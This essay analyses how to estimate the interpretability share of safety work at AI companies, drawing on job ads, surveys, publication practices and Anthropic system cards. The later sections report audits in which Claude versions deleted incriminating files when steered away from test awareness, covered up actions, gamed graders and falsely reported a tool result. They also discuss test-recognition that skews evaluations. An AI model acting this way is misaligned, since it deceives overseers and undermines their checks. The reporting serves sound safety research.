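Job advertisements have an advantage over LinkedIn profiles because the company writes them and often names the team. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, keeps a daily archive of job advertisements from Anthropic and OpenAI, which it lists on its page *Leading AI companies*. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, analysed the advertisements open in early March 2026. Research made up 12% of the open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Sales and related work made up 31% and 28%, up from 17% and 18% a year earlier.

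These percentages measure hiring, and a company can hire many salespeople without moving anyone out of research. Denain and Hutcheson point out that a team with 20 open roles might be large and growing or might not exist yet, and that one listing might lead to ten hires or to none. A team that isn't growing and that nobody leaves would not advertise.

Anthropic's interpretability team in June 2024 is a rare case where we know both a team's size and how many people it wanted to hire. It had 18 members and was looking for at least seven more. Suppose the company's other safety teams had 80 people and eight vacancies. Interpretability would then have made up 18% of the safety staff but 47% of the safety vacancies. Counting advertisements could have given yet another share, because Anthropic sent interested engineers to a single research engineer listing, which may have covered all five engineering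 hires.

The number of open advertisements also depends on how long jobs take to fill. Suppose two teams each hire twelve people a year, with one advertisement per hire, and the first fills each job in a month while the second takes three. On a typical day, the first team has one advertisement open and the second has three, so someone who checks only once will think the second is hiring three times as fast. A daily archive such as Epoch AI's solves this problem, though not the others, because an analyst can count all the different advertisements that appeared over a year.

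*Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, a newsletter post, used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to sort 708 open roles at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Three were for interpretability, all at Anthropic. OpenAI had ten named research teams but only seven research vacancies, and its alignment team was not advertising. The post suggests that the research teams might be full, that OpenAI might be recruiting privately, or that it might have turned from research to products. The vacancies alone don't show which explanation is right. The post also notes that advertisements miss people who move within a company or join when it buys another firm.

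That analysis puts interpretability and alignment under "Research", while "Safety/Security" covers AI safety, trust and safety, and ordinary security engineering. Using the second category as the safety total would therefore leave out interpretability. To calculate interpretability's share of these advertisements, an analyst would have to re-sort the individual listings. Even then, the result would be a share of vacancies on one day, and with only three interpretability roles, one more or one fewer would change it by about a third.

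Job advertisements are more useful for showing that some kind of work exists, or that a company has decided to expand it, than for counting the people who do it. For example, an advertisement for an interpretability team leader would be informative if the company had never mentioned interpretability before.

### Asking the companies

For the summer 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce risks from AI, surveyed the companies directly. It asked for the name, mission and approximate number of full-time-equivalent technical staff of every team that focused mainly on technical safety research. It also asked companies to separate immediate product safety, such as preventing users from getting round safeguards, from longer-term research, and gave mechanistic interpretability as an example of the latter.

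The companies did not give full answers, which would have settled much of the uncertainty described above. OpenAI named eight subteams and projects, including one for mechanistic interpretability, but gave no staff numbers. Anthropic named its alignment, interpretability, red-teaming and safeguards teams "and more", also without numbers. Meta only named its teams, and the published table has no answer from Google DeepMind. Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number, reporting ten or more people in a team that works on product safety.

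The names still confirm that OpenAI had an interpretability group in 2026, which the single label in McAleese's dataset doesn't show. They also suggest that 15 people is now too low a figure for OpenAI's technical safety research, since that would average fewer than two people for each of the eight entries. This isn't conclusive, because OpenAI's list mixed teams with projects and one person could work on several.

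One of the eight entries is called "CoT interpretability", where CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Researchers who study whether this text reflects how the model reached its answer are trying to explain its behaviour, so a broad definition of interpretability could include them, while one that requires looking at the model's internal computations would not. Staff numbers for each team would have let readers calculate the share under either definition.

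The survey's counting rule would have introduced a smaller error. The Future of Life Institute asked for FTEs but told companies to count each person once, under their main team. This counts main jobs, which in the first section's example gave 20 people instead of 25 FTEs. The error matters most where staff often work across teams, and Anthropic described the borders between its own research teams as porous. Numbers with an error of this size would still be much better than no numbers, and a future survey could remove the error by asking how much time people outside the interpretability team spend on interpretability.

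### When AI agents do some of the research

Even perfect staff records would leave out a growing part of the work, because AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) now do research at these companies too. A headcount includes the people who set the agents to work but not the agents' research.

Agent use is also growing much faster than any staff. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the coding-agent use of OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices outside customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. This estimate measures what the agents consume, including on failed attempts, so research output need not grow at the same pace. But two teams of ten people can now differ greatly in how much they get done, depending on how many agents each team runs.

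A headcount gives the wrong share for interpretability if AI agents increase the output of some kinds of safety work more than others. Suppose a company has 20 people in interpretability and 80 in other safety work, and agents raise the output of the 20 by a quarter but double that of the 80. Interpretability then produces as much as 25 people working unaided, and the other safety work as much as 160. Interpretability is therefore 14% of the work, though it still has 20% of the staff. If the two effects were reversed, it would be 29% of the work.

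It is hard to say which of these is closer to the truth. On a task with a clear score, an agent can try a method, check the result and try again. Researchers often have no agreed score for whether an explanation of a model's internal workings is correct, which may make agents less useful for interpretability. But a lot of interpretability is engineering, and agents are good at writing code. In 2024 Anthropic expected engineering to be one of the field's main bottlenecks, so agents that remove it could speed up interpretability more than other safety research.

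Records of how much computing each team's agents use would help, but Anthropic has released such figures only for safety as a whole. In the sample week mentioned in the first section, safety's share of the computing used for AI-driven R&D was twice its share of the computing used for all AI R&D.

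## Tools, negative results and other work that never becomes a paper

Much of the work behind an interpretability paper is software engineering that readers never see. Anthropic described two examples in a June 2024 post recruiting engineers. Both came up as the interpretability team extended its use of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) from a tiny experimental model to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial one.

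### The engineering behind one paper

An SAE learns from a long series of activations. If the activations arrive in a regular order, the SAE can pick up patterns that come only from that order, so the team has to shuffle them first. At first the data fit on a single chip and was easy to shuffle. By the time the team was working on *Towards Monosemanticity*, its October 2023 paper on a one-layer model, it had 100 billion data points of a kilobyte each, or 100 terabytes.

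The team's first method for shuffling large datasets was quick to write but wasteful. It generated a random order for the whole dataset and split the output among many jobs, each of which read all the data and kept only its own part. If each job could hold 100 gigabytes, shuffling 100 terabytes would need 1,000 jobs, which would read 100,000 terabytes in total. Shuffling took hours at first and later took days.

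The replacement shuffles the data in three passes. In the first, each job reads a different 100 gigabytes, shuffles them in memory and splits them into 100 files. The first files from all the jobs make up the first hundredth of the final order, the second files make up the second hundredth, and so on. That turns one shuffle of 100 terabytes into 100 shuffles of one terabyte. The second pass reduces these to pieces of 10 gigabytes, which fit in memory, and the third shuffles each piece. The three passes read only 300 terabytes in total, and the team no longer had to think about shuffling.

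Researchers also needed to see what each feature responds to, so the team wanted to display text excerpts that activate each one to different degrees. The excerpts came from a dataset of 100 million tokens (words or parts of words), so even a million features meant 100 trillion combinations of feature and token. The team split the work into jobs, each covering one part of the text and one group of features. Each job recorded the tokens that activated each feature most strongly, plus a random sample of others that activated it, and further jobs merged the lists. The displays also had to show how the feature responded to the words around each token, but the chosen tokens were scattered across the dataset, so the team added a step that copied the data each group of features needed into a separate file.

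The resulting paper, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024), describes SAEs with up to 34 million features trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. In its list of contributions, one sentence covers the shuffle, crediting Jonathan Marcus with help from Tom Conerly, and two or three more cover the displays. The list also records that ten people took part in a clean-up of the team's code. Such work gets little space because it isn't new. Anthropic's engineers said that the shuffle was not a novel problem, and they adapted their solution from a blog post. Readers who want to know what Claude's features look like also don't need to know how the team shuffled its data.

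Templeton and colleagues wrote that scaling SAEs had been a major priority for the team in the eight months since *Towards Monosemanticity*. The team had 18 members. If half of them worked on it for seven and a half months, the paper took between five and six person-years, yet a paper count gives it the same weight as a short essay. Anthropic also said in a recruitment post that its early interpretability papers had needed relatively little engineering, so the labour behind each paper had risen. If the average interpretability paper took twice as much labour as other safety papers, the 24% of papers that Delaney and colleagues found would correspond to 38% of the labour. The post can't show whether it did, because other safety work also needs a lot of engineering and Anthropic didn't compare the two.

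A headcount would include Marcus and Conerly, but it would miss people who helped from outside the team. *Scaling Monosemanticity* has 26 authors, so at least eight were not on the team of 18. Lists of contributions could help an analyst. The paper's list has five headings for infrastructure, tooling and core algorithms and five for results, which suggests that building the tools was a large part of the project. But the list doesn't include hours, and one heading could cover a week's work or half a year's.

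Some tools do get their own public entries. The index page of Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the interpretability team's website, lists two from December 2021, Garcon and PySvelte, and labels both "infrastructure". In May 2026 the team published HeadVis, a tool for visualising one component of language models. These are exceptions, and nobody outside the company knows how many other tools it has built internally. Coding agents could now write something like the shuffle much faster than engineers did in 2023, but the work would be just as hard for outsiders to see.

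Failed experiments leave even less trace. *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes one in a single sentence. While working on the paper, the team tried a different mathematical penalty for keeping most features inactive. It improved the measurements they used to track progress but made the features harder to interpret, and they didn't know why. According to Anthropic's recruitment post, many research ideas don't work out, so the team waits for signs of success before investing heavily in infrastructure. An abandoned idea may therefore produce neither a paper nor a lasting tool.

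### How to count Circuits Updates

Since May 2023 the team has also released short informal notes called *Circuits Updates*. Anthropic introduced them as a mix of early work it expected to publish more about and minor points it was "unlikely to ever write a paper about". RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automatic copy of the website's news feed, lists 19 of them up to June 2026. They vary a lot in size. The July 2024 update covers five subjects, while the previous month's covers only a comparison of SAE designs. In a more recent update, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) reported that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether the feature will steer the model's behaviour.

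Other researchers cite the notes as they would papers. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) cites the May 2023 note, and *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) cites the January 2025 note. Templeton and colleagues referred readers to the April 2024 note for a fuller account of how they trained their SAEs. A count that excludes the Updates therefore misses work that other people rely on.

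Counting each of them as a paper can change the result considerably. Eight appeared in the period that Delaney and colleagues studied, and their count of 19 interpretability papers included at least one. If it included all eight, removing them would leave 11 papers out of 72, or 15%. If it included only one, adding the other seven would give 26 out of 87, or 30%.

Delaney and colleagues relied on what each company called a paper, but Anthropic's labels are inconsistent. In a spring 2024 version of its interpretability team's index, only two entries are labeled "paper", both from before April 2022. *Towards Monosemanticity* has no label, so a count based strictly on that index's labels would leave out one of the team's best-known papers.

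The notes can also lead to double counting. A June note in *Circuits Updates* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) described an SAE that works on activations averaged over a whole conversation turn. An ordinary SAE produces a separate set of features for every token, which can produce millions of feature activations in one transcript. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged that the averaged features described a turn more completely 77% of the time, though they were worse for picking out one turn from ten. The experiment also has a full paper, so counting both the note and the paper would count one project twice. The website's feed also includes two items from the blog of Anthropic's alignment team, so anyone counting work from both sites would have to decide which team to credit.

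Even an ordinary paper can appear in two places years apart. Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity* on its own website in May 2024, but the paper reached arXiv, the server that Delaney and colleagues searched, only in May 2026. A count based on arXiv dates would place it two years too late.

The fairest approach is probably to report the share both with and without informal notes, after merging each note with any full paper on the same work. The same rule has to apply to every team, including the alignment researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, who post notes on their own blogs.

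### Publication decisions at the three companies

Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, from March 2023, partly explains the company's rules for publishing research. It divides that research into three areas. Anthropic generally doesn't publish the first, capabilities research, because it doesn't want to speed up progress in AI. It places no such restriction on "alignment capabilities", which includes training methods such as human feedback, or on "alignment science", which includes mechanistic interpretability. Interpretability is therefore publishable in principle, unless a result turns out to make models more capable.

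*On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 forum post, reports what two unnamed Anthropic researchers said about how the company decides what to publish. One said in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when doing so hurt it commercially, though it didn't publish everything. The other said more recently that researchers were "generally very free to publish things", but that teams "do some calculus" to weigh how useful the research is against the effort of publishing it. Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder who co-wrote *Scaling Monosemanticity*, has described weighing the expected benefit to safety against the risk of speeding up capabilities. An internal tool would often not be worth the effort of publishing, because outsiders without Anthropic's systems would have little use for it.

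Published papers can also leave out details. Templeton and colleagues omitted the size of Claude 3 Sonnet and the units on some graphs, for both safety and competitive reasons, but their paper is still counted as fully public.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, based on interviews with seven current and former research scientists, that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish AI research. According to the findings quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Three former researchers said that DeepMind was most reluctant to share innovations that competitors could use and results that made its Gemini models look bad. DeepMind also held back research that exposed weaknesses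 in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*.

An embargo affects a count mainly soon after it begins. Suppose DeepMind had applied its embargo to all safety papers except those on interpretability, and had kept producing papers at a constant rate. In the first year, half of the other safety papers would have been delayed until the second, and a true interpretability share of 24% would have looked like 39%. In the second year, the delayed papers would have replaced the newly embargoed ones, and the count would have shown 24% again. The real effect must be smaller, because the embargo covered only papers that DeepMind considered strategic. A paper that a colleague blocks altogether is a bigger problem, because it never appears in any year's count.

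DeepMind's tighter publication rules may also have changed who works there. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reported that DeepMind was hiring about two researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, compared with about twelve in 2023. The founder of Zeki Data, the firm that compiled the figures, pointed out that the decline coincided with the tighter rules. Pay at rival companies, frustration and low morale also contributed, so nobody can say how many people left because they couldn't publish. If the people who most wanted to publish were the most likely to leave, the share of DeepMind's work that outsiders can see would have fallen further than the rules alone would cause. DeepMind said in 2025 that it remained committed to publishing research.

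The best-known testimony about OpenAI comes from Calvin French-Owen, who wrote about the company after leaving in 2025. He had worked there for just over a year (Willison, 2025, *Reflections on OpenAI*). French-Owen wrote that many people at OpenAI were developing safety systems, mostly for practical risks such as hate speech, self-harm and help with biological weapons, and that "most of the work which is done isn't published". Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, gave a different account on LessWrong, saying that OpenAI published most of its research on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) and that the unpublished work was usually on practical risks.

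The two accounts are compatible if OpenAI does much more work on practical risks than on existential ones. For example, a safety organisation of 100 people might have 10 in interpretability, 20 in other long-term research and 70 working on practical risks. If outsiders could see 80% of the long-term work, including interpretability, but only 10% of the practical work, they would see the equivalent of 31 people's work. Most of the work would be hidden, as French-Owen said, and interpretability would appear to be 26% of safety work (8 of 31) when it was really 10%. An analyst who counted only long-term research as safety would get 33% (8 of 24), which is interpretability's true share of long-term research.

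Gao's account may be too favourable. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, recalled pushback on several projects that drew attention to existential risk. Gao replied that others had probably met such obstacles too, and that someone less willing to ignore the company's incentives might have had a different experience. *On closed-door AI safety research* cites a former policy researcher who said that approval to publish had become harder to get, especially for a paper that described a problem without a solution. Another former employee said that the Superalignment team, which OpenAI has since disbanded, had mostly been free to publish. None of these people gave figures for interpretability.

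### Reasons for keeping work unpublished

*On closed-door AI safety research* expresses confidence that the companies keep some safety research internal, but much less confidence about why. The likely reasons affect interpretability differently from other safety work.

| Reason | Does it hide interpretability more or less than other safety work? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Effort of publishing | Unclear, perhaps less at Anthropic | Anecdote, plus Anthropic's public notes |
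| Negative or minor results | Probably more | Inference from how the research works |
| Commercial value | Probably less | Mostly anecdote |
| Security | Probably less | Inference from what the papers would reveal |
| Reputation | Probably less | Anecdote |

Writing up a project takes time that researchers could spend on the next one. According to the forum post, they may not bother to describe engineering-heavy work if each improvement seems minor, even when the improvements add up to real progress. This applies to evaluation software and product safeguards as well as the software behind SAEs. Gao thought that OpenAI rewarded people more for putting safety measures into products than for writing papers, which would make product safeguards especially likely to go unpublished. At Anthropic, interpretability researchers can publish small results with little effort in the Circuits Updates, though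 the alignment team's blog does much the same for its own work.

Unpublished negative results probably hide more interpretability work than evaluation work, because a failed interpretability experiment is harder to turn into a finding. When an evaluation shows that a model can't help someone build a weapon, the company can report that reassuring result in its system card. When an interpretability method fails, the researchers may not know whether they used the wrong method or there was nothing to find. Templeton and colleagues admitted that they lacked rigorous ways to check whether their features reflected what the model was computing. Anthropic's Updates fill some of this gap, but they contain only what the team chose to share.

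Commercial value seems a stronger reason to withhold training methods than interpretability. A commenter on the forum post argued that companies would not want to publish research on scalable oversight, which aims to help people supervise AI on tasks they can't easily check, because it also makes models more capable. The published record is evidence against a general ban, since Delaney and colleagues put this research in their human-feedback category, the largest in the corrected count with 31 of the 80 papers. Companies could still be withholding more of it than of interpretability, but we can't tell from the published papers. Interpretability has commercial uses too. The forum post mentions techniques that could show how to make a model more efficient, and a LessWrong user recalled that some of Anthropic's published interpretability research had helped others advance capabilities.

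Companies have a security reason to withhold successful attacks on their models and details of their defences. Most interpretability papers contain neither, although a description of a probe used as a safeguard might help someone evade it. Another concern is that future models will learn from papers about AI. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, uses the term "self-fulfilling misalignment" for the possibility that a model trained on descriptions of misbehaving AI becomes more likely to misbehave. A company worried about this would be more reluctant to publish demonstrations of deception than a better way to train an SAE.

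Almost all the evidence about reputation comes from individual researchers' memories. According to the Financial Times' sources and the former OpenAI staff, their companies disliked papers that embarrassed them or described unsolved problems. Evaluations and attempts to break safeguards produce such papers more often than interpretability does. A reader of the forum post recalled that many news articles vilified Claude after Anthropic published tests in which the model blackmailed people or reported users to the authorities. Interpretability papers can also embarrass a company, for example by describing features linked to deception, but many interpretability findings are harmless curiosities such as the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

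The reasons for interpretability being more visible than other safety work outnumber the reasons for its being less visible, but one strong effect can outweigh several weak ones. If the reasons act independently, their effects on the visibility ratio *r* multiply. Suppose that security and reputation each make interpretability 1.2 times as visible as other safety work, while unpublished failures make it 0.7 times as visible. The product is almost one, so the observed share would be about right.

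A company could replace most of this guesswork by counting how many projects each safety team finished and how many it published. If interpretability researchers had published 12 of 30 projects and everyone else 20 of 100, the visibility rates would be 40% and 20%, and *r* would be 2. The company would have to count abandoned projects too, or negative results would stay hidden. It would also need to report the time staff spend maintaining shared tools, because that work belongs to many projects and never finishes.

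## Interpretability inside the audits of Claude models

Some interpretability work never becomes a paper but is published in system cards. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from September 2025, has 26 pages on the model's internals. Anthropic believed this was the first such investigation of a leading model before its release. Later Claude system cards also include this kind of work. Most of the counts described so far would miss or misclassify it.

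### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from signs of a test

Anthropic tests its models in invented scenarios that give them a chance to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence before an inspection. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. In one set of 100 scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked more than 80% of the time that it seemed to be in a test, and it never misbehaved. The researchers wanted to know how it would behave if it thought the scenarios were real.

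They first compared an early version of the model with the final one to see what had changed during training, using an SAE trained on activations from the middle of the network. On several sets of test scenarios, a feature for fake or suspicious content had grown more than almost any other.

The researchers then assembled 14 vectors that might represent awareness of a test. Ten were SAE features, and four came from pairs of contrasting texts. To make one of these four, they recorded the model's activations for a sentence about an AI being tested in a simulated conversation, and subtracted the activations for a similar sentence about an ordinary conversation. While the model worked through the scenarios, they subtracted one vector at a time from its activations at every token.

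On the 100 scenarios, every vector made the model mention tests less often, and some made it misbehave. In one scenario, the model normally refused to delete files that incriminated it, but deleted them when the researchers subtracted the testing vector.

| Test | Mentioned a test, unsteered | Misbehaved, unsteered | Misbehaved, steered | Claude Sonnet 4, unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented scenarios | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the vector | about 11% |
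| Sabotage of research, 50 scenarios | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

The rise from 0% to 8% or 9% is therefore the largest effect of any vector, on the set of scenarios where steering worked best. Most vectors produced rates between 0% and 5%. The highest of 14 results is probably due partly to luck, and each percentage point represents a single scenario.

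As a control, the researchers steered with ten random SAE features at the same strength as the chosen ones. The model never misbehaved, so disturbing the network is not enough to cause misbehaviour. The control is weaker for the four vectors made from contrasting texts, because their strengths varied. Anthropic also couldn't rule out that some vectors represented both awareness of a test and something closer to ethics. The experiment is still good evidence that the original 0% misbehaviour rate depended partly on the model recognising the test.

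### Looking inside Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes three main interpretability tools. The researchers used SAE features to see which concepts were active, and attribution graphs to trace how features influenced one another and led to a particular output. They also used an activation oracle, a copy of the model trained to take in an activation and describe its content in text.

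The interpretability tools worked best in combination. In one test, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a maths problem whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool that wrongly returned 492. The model answered 491 and claimed that the tool had returned it. Features related to deception were active, so the researchers suspected that the model meant to mislead the user. An attribution graph instead suggested that the model had worked out 491 while reading the question, and that this stored answer had outweighed the tool's.

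The activation oracle complicated this explanation by describing the response as deceptive when the researchers applied it just after the wrong report. Anthropic concluded that the model had not set out to deceive, but that its activations represented the report as misleading after the model had made it. Behavioural testing had found the problem, but the model's answer alone would have fitted either explanation.

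In another case, early versions of the model sometimes answered English messages in a different language. The model replied in Russian to a distressed user who was drinking vodka at three in the morning. The activation oracle's output mentioned Russian several words before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's message. The researchers found the same early signs in four other conversations, in which the model had switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish.

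They also repeated the steering experiment. Steering with one vector for test awareness moderately increased misbehaviour in simulated conversations, mostly by making the model more willing to help with misuse. Steering had almost no effect in tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing people for crimes.

More interpretability appears in the chapter on model welfare, which considers whether Claude might have morally significant experiences. During training, the model sometimes calculated the right answer to a problem but kept writing a wrong one, with growing signs of distress. In one example it worked out 24 and wrote 48. An attribution graph traced the 48 to a feature that was already active while the model read the problem, which suggested that the model had memorised a wrong answer from training. Someone counting safety work would miss this investigation if they counted only the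 alignment chapter, and would deliberately exclude it if they didn't regard model welfare as safety.

### Findings from Claude Mythos Preview

In April, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview brought most of this work together in one long section. The researchers had begun to monitor training on a larger scale. They chose SAE features for concepts such as deception and cheating, and flagged samples from training in which one of these was unusually active. Claude sorted the flagged samples into groups and discarded uninteresting ones, such as fiction about deception, before people read the most worrying groups. In one sample, a feature for "strategic manipulation" became active as the model searched for files that would reveal how its work would be graded.

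The researchers also ran steering experiments on real coding sessions in which the model had done something destructive. They cut each session off just before that point and had the model continue. Unexpectedly, adding vectors for peaceful or relaxed emotions made destructive actions more common and deliberation rarer. Vectors for frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect, as did those for a cautious or perfectionist character.

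In two sessions, earlier versions of the model covered up what they had done. One version designed a workaround for its file permissions that would delete itself after running. The other accidentally saw the answer to its task, used it, and widened its stated margin of error to make the result look less suspicious. Features for manipulation and for avoiding suspicion were active during the cover-ups. Anthropic did not observe this behaviour in the final version.

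The researchers estimated how often Mythos Preview recognised a test without mentioning it. In simulated audits, 7.6% of its turns showed signs of recognition, mostly in its activations and not in its text. In real coding sessions inside Anthropic, about 0.3% of turns did. The researchers also found a few cases during training in which the model's activations represented a grader that its text did not mention. In one, the model had used a forbidden macro, then added a line to its code stating that it had used none.

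Much of this evidence came from the same text-writing tool as in February, which can produce made-up details. In one case its output repeatedly mentioned grading, but the researchers found no SAE feature for awareness of a grader. They thought the SAE was probably too limited to have learned one. They didn't test whether awareness of a grader had changed the model's behavior.

In the later system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model's internals showed awareness that some of its reckless actions broke the rules. It also introduced more detailed measurements of the model's awareness of tests and grading. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic found that the model's internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use, but that this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

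### How a natural language autoencoder works

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) explained how they had trained the activation oracle in the Opus 4.6 card in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The oracle is half of a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which consists of two copies of the model under study. One turns an activation into text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text.

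1. Researchers run text through the original model, which they leave unchanged, and save the activation for one token, usually from a layer about two thirds of the way through the network.
2. They insert the activation into the input of the copy called the verbalizer, in place of a word. The verbalizer writes a few short paragraphs about what the activation represents.
3. The other copy, the reconstructor, reads only these paragraphs and produces a new activation.
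4. Researchers measure the distance between the new activation and the original.
5. They adjust both copies to reduce this distance, then repeat the process with many other activations.

Researchers can train one copy, the reconstructor, directly on its errors because they know which activation it should have produced. They have no correct description to give the other copy, the verbalizer, so they use reinforcement learning to reward it for descriptions that lead to a better reconstruction.

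If *h* is the original activation, *ĥ* the reconstruction and *m* the average activation, the score is

1 − (average of |*h* − *ĥ*|²) / (average of |*h* − *m*|²).

A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The NLAs in the paper scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The two copies could develop a private code that scores well but that people can't read. In some early experiments, the text became garbled while the score improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore asked Claude Opus 4.5 to imagine and describe what a language model would be processing as it read a passage, and began by training both copies on these readable descriptions. When they later paraphrased the copies' descriptions or translated them into French, the score fell only slightly, so the copies were probably not relying on hidden signals in the wording.

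The researchers also checked whether the descriptions matched something that influenced the model. Given the first line of a couplet about someone grabbing a carrot, Opus 4.6 normally ended the second line with "rabbit". The description at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed it to a mouse, rebuilt activations from both descriptions, and used the difference as a steering vector. About half the time, this made the model rhyme with "mouse" or "house" instead.

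Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, reports a more practical test. The researchers had trained a small Claude model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. AI agents then tried to discover the model's motive without seeing its training data. Agents with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents that had only other tools.

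An NLA's description can also be wrong. Descriptions from the NLA for Opus 4.6 sometimes included quotes that weren't in the text. General themes were more reliable than specific details, and claims that recurred over several tokens were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using NLAs to suggest explanations and other methods to check them.

NLAs don't show how a network performs a calculation, and the researchers describe them as non-mechanistic. A strict count of mechanistic interpretability would therefore exclude them, even though they are used to examine activations and the paper appeared on the interpretability team's website.

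### Three months from use to publication

The researchers used NLAs on Opus 4.6 before its release in early February 2026 and published the paper on 7 May, a delay of at least three months. The delay was longer if measured from the first use or the invention of the method, but the paper gives neither date.

The February card did mention the method, but called it an "activation oracle". The tool wrote free-form text about activations, and the card left the details of its training to "forthcoming work". In April, Anthropic renamed it "activation verbalizer" to distinguish it from an earlier kind of activation oracle that learned to answer specific questions about activations. In May, it became part of a natural language autoencoder. A search for "natural language autoencoder" would have missed the earlier uses, and counting each name as a separate method would have counted it three times.

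A three-month delay does not affect a count for the whole of 2026, because the card and the paper appeared in the same year. It matters more if the count stops at the end of March, or if one kind of work is growing quickly. Suppose interpretability makes up 20% of a company's safety work and doubles every year, while the rest stays level and is published immediately. If interpretability work is published three months late, the published record would contain only 84% of the current amount, and interpretability's share would appear to be 17%.

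### How different counts would record an audit

A count of papers might leave out system cards, as Strauss and colleagues did for Anthropic and OpenAI. Or it might treat each card as one evaluation paper, or split it into several. Suppose a company publishes 20 interpretability papers, 30 other safety papers and six system cards in a year.

| Treatment of the six cards | Interpretability papers | All safety papers | Share |
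|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 20 | 50 | 40% |
| One evaluation paper each | 20 | 56 | 36% |
| One paper each, a quarter of it interpretability | 21.5 | 56 | 38% |
| Ten papers each, two of them on interpretability | 32 | 110 | 29% |

The last row includes the most interpretability work but has the lowest interpretability share, because most of each system card covers other topics. An analyst who adds system cards to capture hidden interpretability work may therefore find that its share falls.

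It is hard to pick out the interpretability work in a system card from the headings. The contents lists for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview don't use the word "interpretability". Their headings refer to "white-box" analysis, "internal representations" or the behaviour under investigation. The contents list for Claude Opus 4.5 puts a follow-up interpretability investigation directly after behavioural examples of the same kind of deception, so an analyst has to read the text to separate the two.

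Page counts give a rough idea of how much of the published audits covers model internals, though they don't measure effort. In the Opus 4.6 card, the main passages on internals fill about 18 of the 68 pages on alignment, or 26%. For Mythos Preview, the figure is 32 of 91 pages, or 35%. Passages on internals, including the investigation of distress, make up about 13% of all the safety chapters in the Opus 4.6 card.

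Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model sold with two levels of safeguards, so an analyst could count it as one audit or two. Reading all the cards takes time. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 The System Card*, a commentary on LessWrong, treats a length of more than 200 pages as usual.

Some work also appears in more than one document. The NLA paper includes the case of the wrong tool result, which is also in the Opus 4.6 card, and the case of the forbidden macro, which is also in the Mythos Preview card. Anthropic's shorter account covers some of the same findings. An analyst who counts each document would record four items, although much of the work is the same. Counting only the paper would leave out the steering experiments and the monitoring of training that appear only in the cards.

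A headcount avoids this double counting, but it can miss people outside the interpretability team. Kit Fraser-Taliente invented the method while in the Anthropic Fellows Program. The paper has 20 authors and thanks 16 other people at Anthropic by name for help with infrastructure. Neither the paper nor the cards give the hours anyone spent on the audits. Job advertisements would be even less informative, since one for an interpretability researcher needn't mention how much of the job is auditing.

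Computing is just as hard to measure. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the main stage of training an NLA for Gemma 3, an open model from Google with 27 billion parameters, took a day and a half on 16 chips, or 576 chip-hours. They give no such figure for Claude, so an outsider can't calculate how much computing this part of the audits used.

### Interpretability, evaluation or both

One argument for counting this work as interpretability is that the researchers examined activations, trained SAEs and traced the causes of particular outputs. They could not have told a stored answer from deliberate deception by reading the reply, or found unspoken awareness of a test by counting how often the model mentioned one. Another argument is that the work needs specialists, which matters when estimating how much interpretability talent a company has.

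One reason to count this work as evaluation is that Anthropic did it to decide whether a model was safe to release and what to disclose about it. In the steering experiments, the researchers used interpretability to change the model but measured its behaviour with the same kind of scenarios and scoring as in an ordinary test. The 8% to 9% for Sonnet 4.5, for example, is a rate of bad actions. Counting all this work as interpretability would mislead a funder who wants to know how much basic research a company does on neural networks.

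Some methods are hard to classify as interpretability, whatever their purpose. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic lists four methods for interpreting the model's internals. The fourth has the model write the user's next message instead of its own. After the false report about the tool, the imagined user asked whether the answer was really 491, which suggested that the model had registered that something was wrong. This helps explain the model's behaviour, but the researchers only read text the model produced.

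Splitting the work by effort avoids having to count all of it or none of it as interpretability. Suppose a company has 100 safety FTEs, 20 of them on its interpretability team. Four of those 20 go to audits, and alignment researchers contribute another two FTEs using interpretability tools in the same audits.

| How the audit work counts | Interpretability FTEs | Share |
|---|---|---|
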